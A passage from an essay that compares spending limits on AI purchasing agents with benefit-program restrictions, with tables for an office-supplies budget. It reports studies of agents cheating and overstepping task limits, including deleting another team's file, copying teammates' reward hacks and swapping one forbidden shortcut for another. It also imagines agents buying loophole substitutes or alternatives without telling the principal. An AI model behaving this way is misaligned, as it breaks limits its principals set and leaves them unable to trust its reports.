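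*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct way to test a model for mental accounting. In one version of a story, an investment is lost, and the model rates whether to make another like it. In the other, the same amount is lost for an unrelated reason before the investment is made. Since the loss is equal, a difference between the ratings suggests that the model assigns the sums to separate accounts. An answer about a hypothetical investment would still be weak evidence of how an agent would use two payment cards.

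A principal can keep an agent from switching to other money by giving it only one restricted account. No benefit agency could do this, because recipients usually have at least some money of their own. If the check works, purchases of barred goods through that account should fall to zero rather than by an eighth, although the principal may still buy the cola herself.

An agent that still has a task to complete has a reason to look for the nearest substitute that the rule allows, like the SNAP shoppers who moved from cola to lemonade. Suppose a manager tells her agent to buy a $50 gift for a colleague but bars gift cards. The agent might buy store credit under another name, which would comply with the product list but defeat the rule's purpose.

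### Whether an agent obeys the limit

An agent may also respect a limit because its instructions contain one, even if no seller or issuer enforces it. Models differ greatly in how reliably they follow rules on other tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

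According to Faisal, the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. This resembles a bad purchase in that the agent did what the user asked by breaking a limit it should have respected. But the scenarios do not measure spending, so a principal should not read 0.8 percent as the chance that her agent will exceed a budget.

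The UK AI Security Institute's definition of cheating is closer to breaking a spending limit. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the detection software can miss some cheating.

Clearer instructions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models the instructions sometimes made cheating more common. Models also sometimes replaced one forbidden shortcut with another.

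A model may be more likely to break a limit during a cybersecurity task than when buying paper. Still, a purchasing agent faces a similar conflict if it can finish its job only by exceeding a limit. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions and choosing a model that follows rules well are reasonable steps, but the payment system should enforce the limit too.

Workarounds may also spread faster among agents than among people. Benefit recipients learn about them from friends, or from campaigners like those who organize voucher swaps in Germany. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with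 a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These experiments did not involve purchases either. But if a company's purchasing agents share a log of past orders that includes every failed attempt to get around a limit, other agents may copy those attempts. The company could record these attempts in a separate log for human reviewers.

### Who bears a wrong refusal

When a store wrongly refuses an agent's order for toner, the principal's office cannot print, so she has a reason to fix the limit that blocked the order. She can fix it because she set it. A mother on WIC has the same kind of reason when a cereal is missing from the state's list, but she cannot add it.

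AP2 provides for some of these cases. If a seller or payment company cannot tell whether an order satisfies the mandate, it can return an error that requires the principal to come back and approve the order herself. This should prevent many wrong refusals, but it interrupts her. If the requests come too often, she may start to approve them without reading, and the check will then protect her much less.

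The principal may also never hear about a refusal. A shopper whose card fails at the till knows at once, but an agent might order a more expensive cartridge from another seller without saying so. The principal should therefore have her agent report each refusal and any substitute it bought.

Most of the other objections to benefit limits are much weaker when a principal restricts her own agent, because she chose the limits herself and nobody is shamed in a checkout line. She is more like the Australians who asked for income management than those the government forced onto it.

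The objections apply again when somebody else sets the limit. If a SNAP recipient in Texas sends an agent to do her shopping, she still cannot buy soda with her benefits, and using an agent does not make the limit any more respectful of her choices. The objections apply only partly to an employer's limit on an employee's agent. The employer has a strong claim to decide how its money is spent, but the employee goes without supplies when a store refuses a valid order.

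### The case against the comparison

A skeptic could reasonably reject the comparison between benefit recipients and AI agents. Benefit programs restrict people who have needs, some desperate enough to sell their benefits for half their value. An agent has no such needs, and its developer can retrain it if it misbehaves. On this view, limits on agents mainly prevent software errors, and the right evidence would come from software tests or company purchasing cards.

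This argument is convincing for findings that depend on what recipients want or how they think. A principal can learn very little about her agent from the price of resold food stamps, the fall in soda purchases or the rise in stigma. The skeptic is also right that agents are easier to study. A developer can repeat the same purchase a thousand times with one rule changed, which no benefit agency could do with a family's groceries.

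But many problems in benefit programs do not come from the recipient's wants. An issuer that sees only a total cannot tell toner from headphones, whether a person or an agent filled the basket. A product list is out of date as soon as a manufacturer releases something new. A dishonest seller wants money whoever the customer is. And a person can still manipulate an agent with no wants of its own into buying what that person wants.

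Evidence from company purchasing cards would also be useful, especially where an employee directs the agent. Those cards use the same merchant category codes, so the evidence would probably show many of the same problems with sellers and product lists. Benefit programs offer much more evidence about what happens when spenders and sellers work together against the provider.

### A $1,000 office-supplies budget

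Suppose an office manager gives her agent $1,000 for office supplies. Through a mixture of good judgment, misunderstanding and misleading product pages, the agent tries to place five separate orders:

| Product | Seller | Price | Does the manager's rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | Office-supply store | $200 | Yes |
| Gift card | Office-supply store | $150 | No |
| Toner | General online store | $300 | Yes |
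| Headphones | General online store | $250 | No |
| Label maker | General online store | $100 | Yes, but it is too new to be on her product list |

A perfect check would approve $600 and refuse $400. The next table shows the result of each method if both sellers are honest.

| Method | Approved | Barred goods that get through | Allowed goods refused | Who would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
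| Budget and expiry only | $1,000 | $400 | $0 | The manager, if she looks at the deliveries |
| Office-supply store only | $350 | $150 | $400 | Staff, when the toner runs out, but perhaps nobody for the gift card |
| Both stores approved | $1,000 | $400 | $0 | The manager, if she looks at the deliveries |
| Approved product codes | $500 | $0 | $100 | The agent, and the manager if it tells her |
| Approved product codes, with other orders sent to the manager | $600 | $0, if she reads the requests | $0 | The manager, before the purchase |
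| Budget, with a later review of receipts | $1,000 | $400 until the review | $0 | Whoever reviews the receipts |

The second and third rows show the mixed-seller problem. Adding the general online store lets the agent buy the toner and the label maker, but it also lets the agent buy the headphones. A standard blockchain payment would restrict purchases no better than the arrangement in the third row.

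Approved product codes work much better but require some preparation. Under AP2's rules, the manager would sign separate mandates for the paper and the toner, because a single product list cannot cover two orders. In the fifth row, she also has to answer three requests, for the label maker, the gift card and the headphones. This work is manageable for five orders but would be tedious for five hundred.

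At $5 a receipt, as in the earlier example of health claims, checking all five receipts later costs $25 and uncovers $400 of barred purchases. Software could probably do most of the checking by comparing the signed baskets with the rule. But some of the money may not be recovered, because even if the store accepts the headphones as a return, somebody may already have spent the gift card.

The results change if a seller is dishonest. Suppose the agent orders the paper from a new shop that the manager approved for its low price. The shop signs a basket with the right product code and total, takes the $200 and sends nothing. The order passes every check in the table, including the review of receipts. The manager will find out when the office runs out of paper, but if the agent had bought a $200 market report that nobody was waiting to read, she might never find out.
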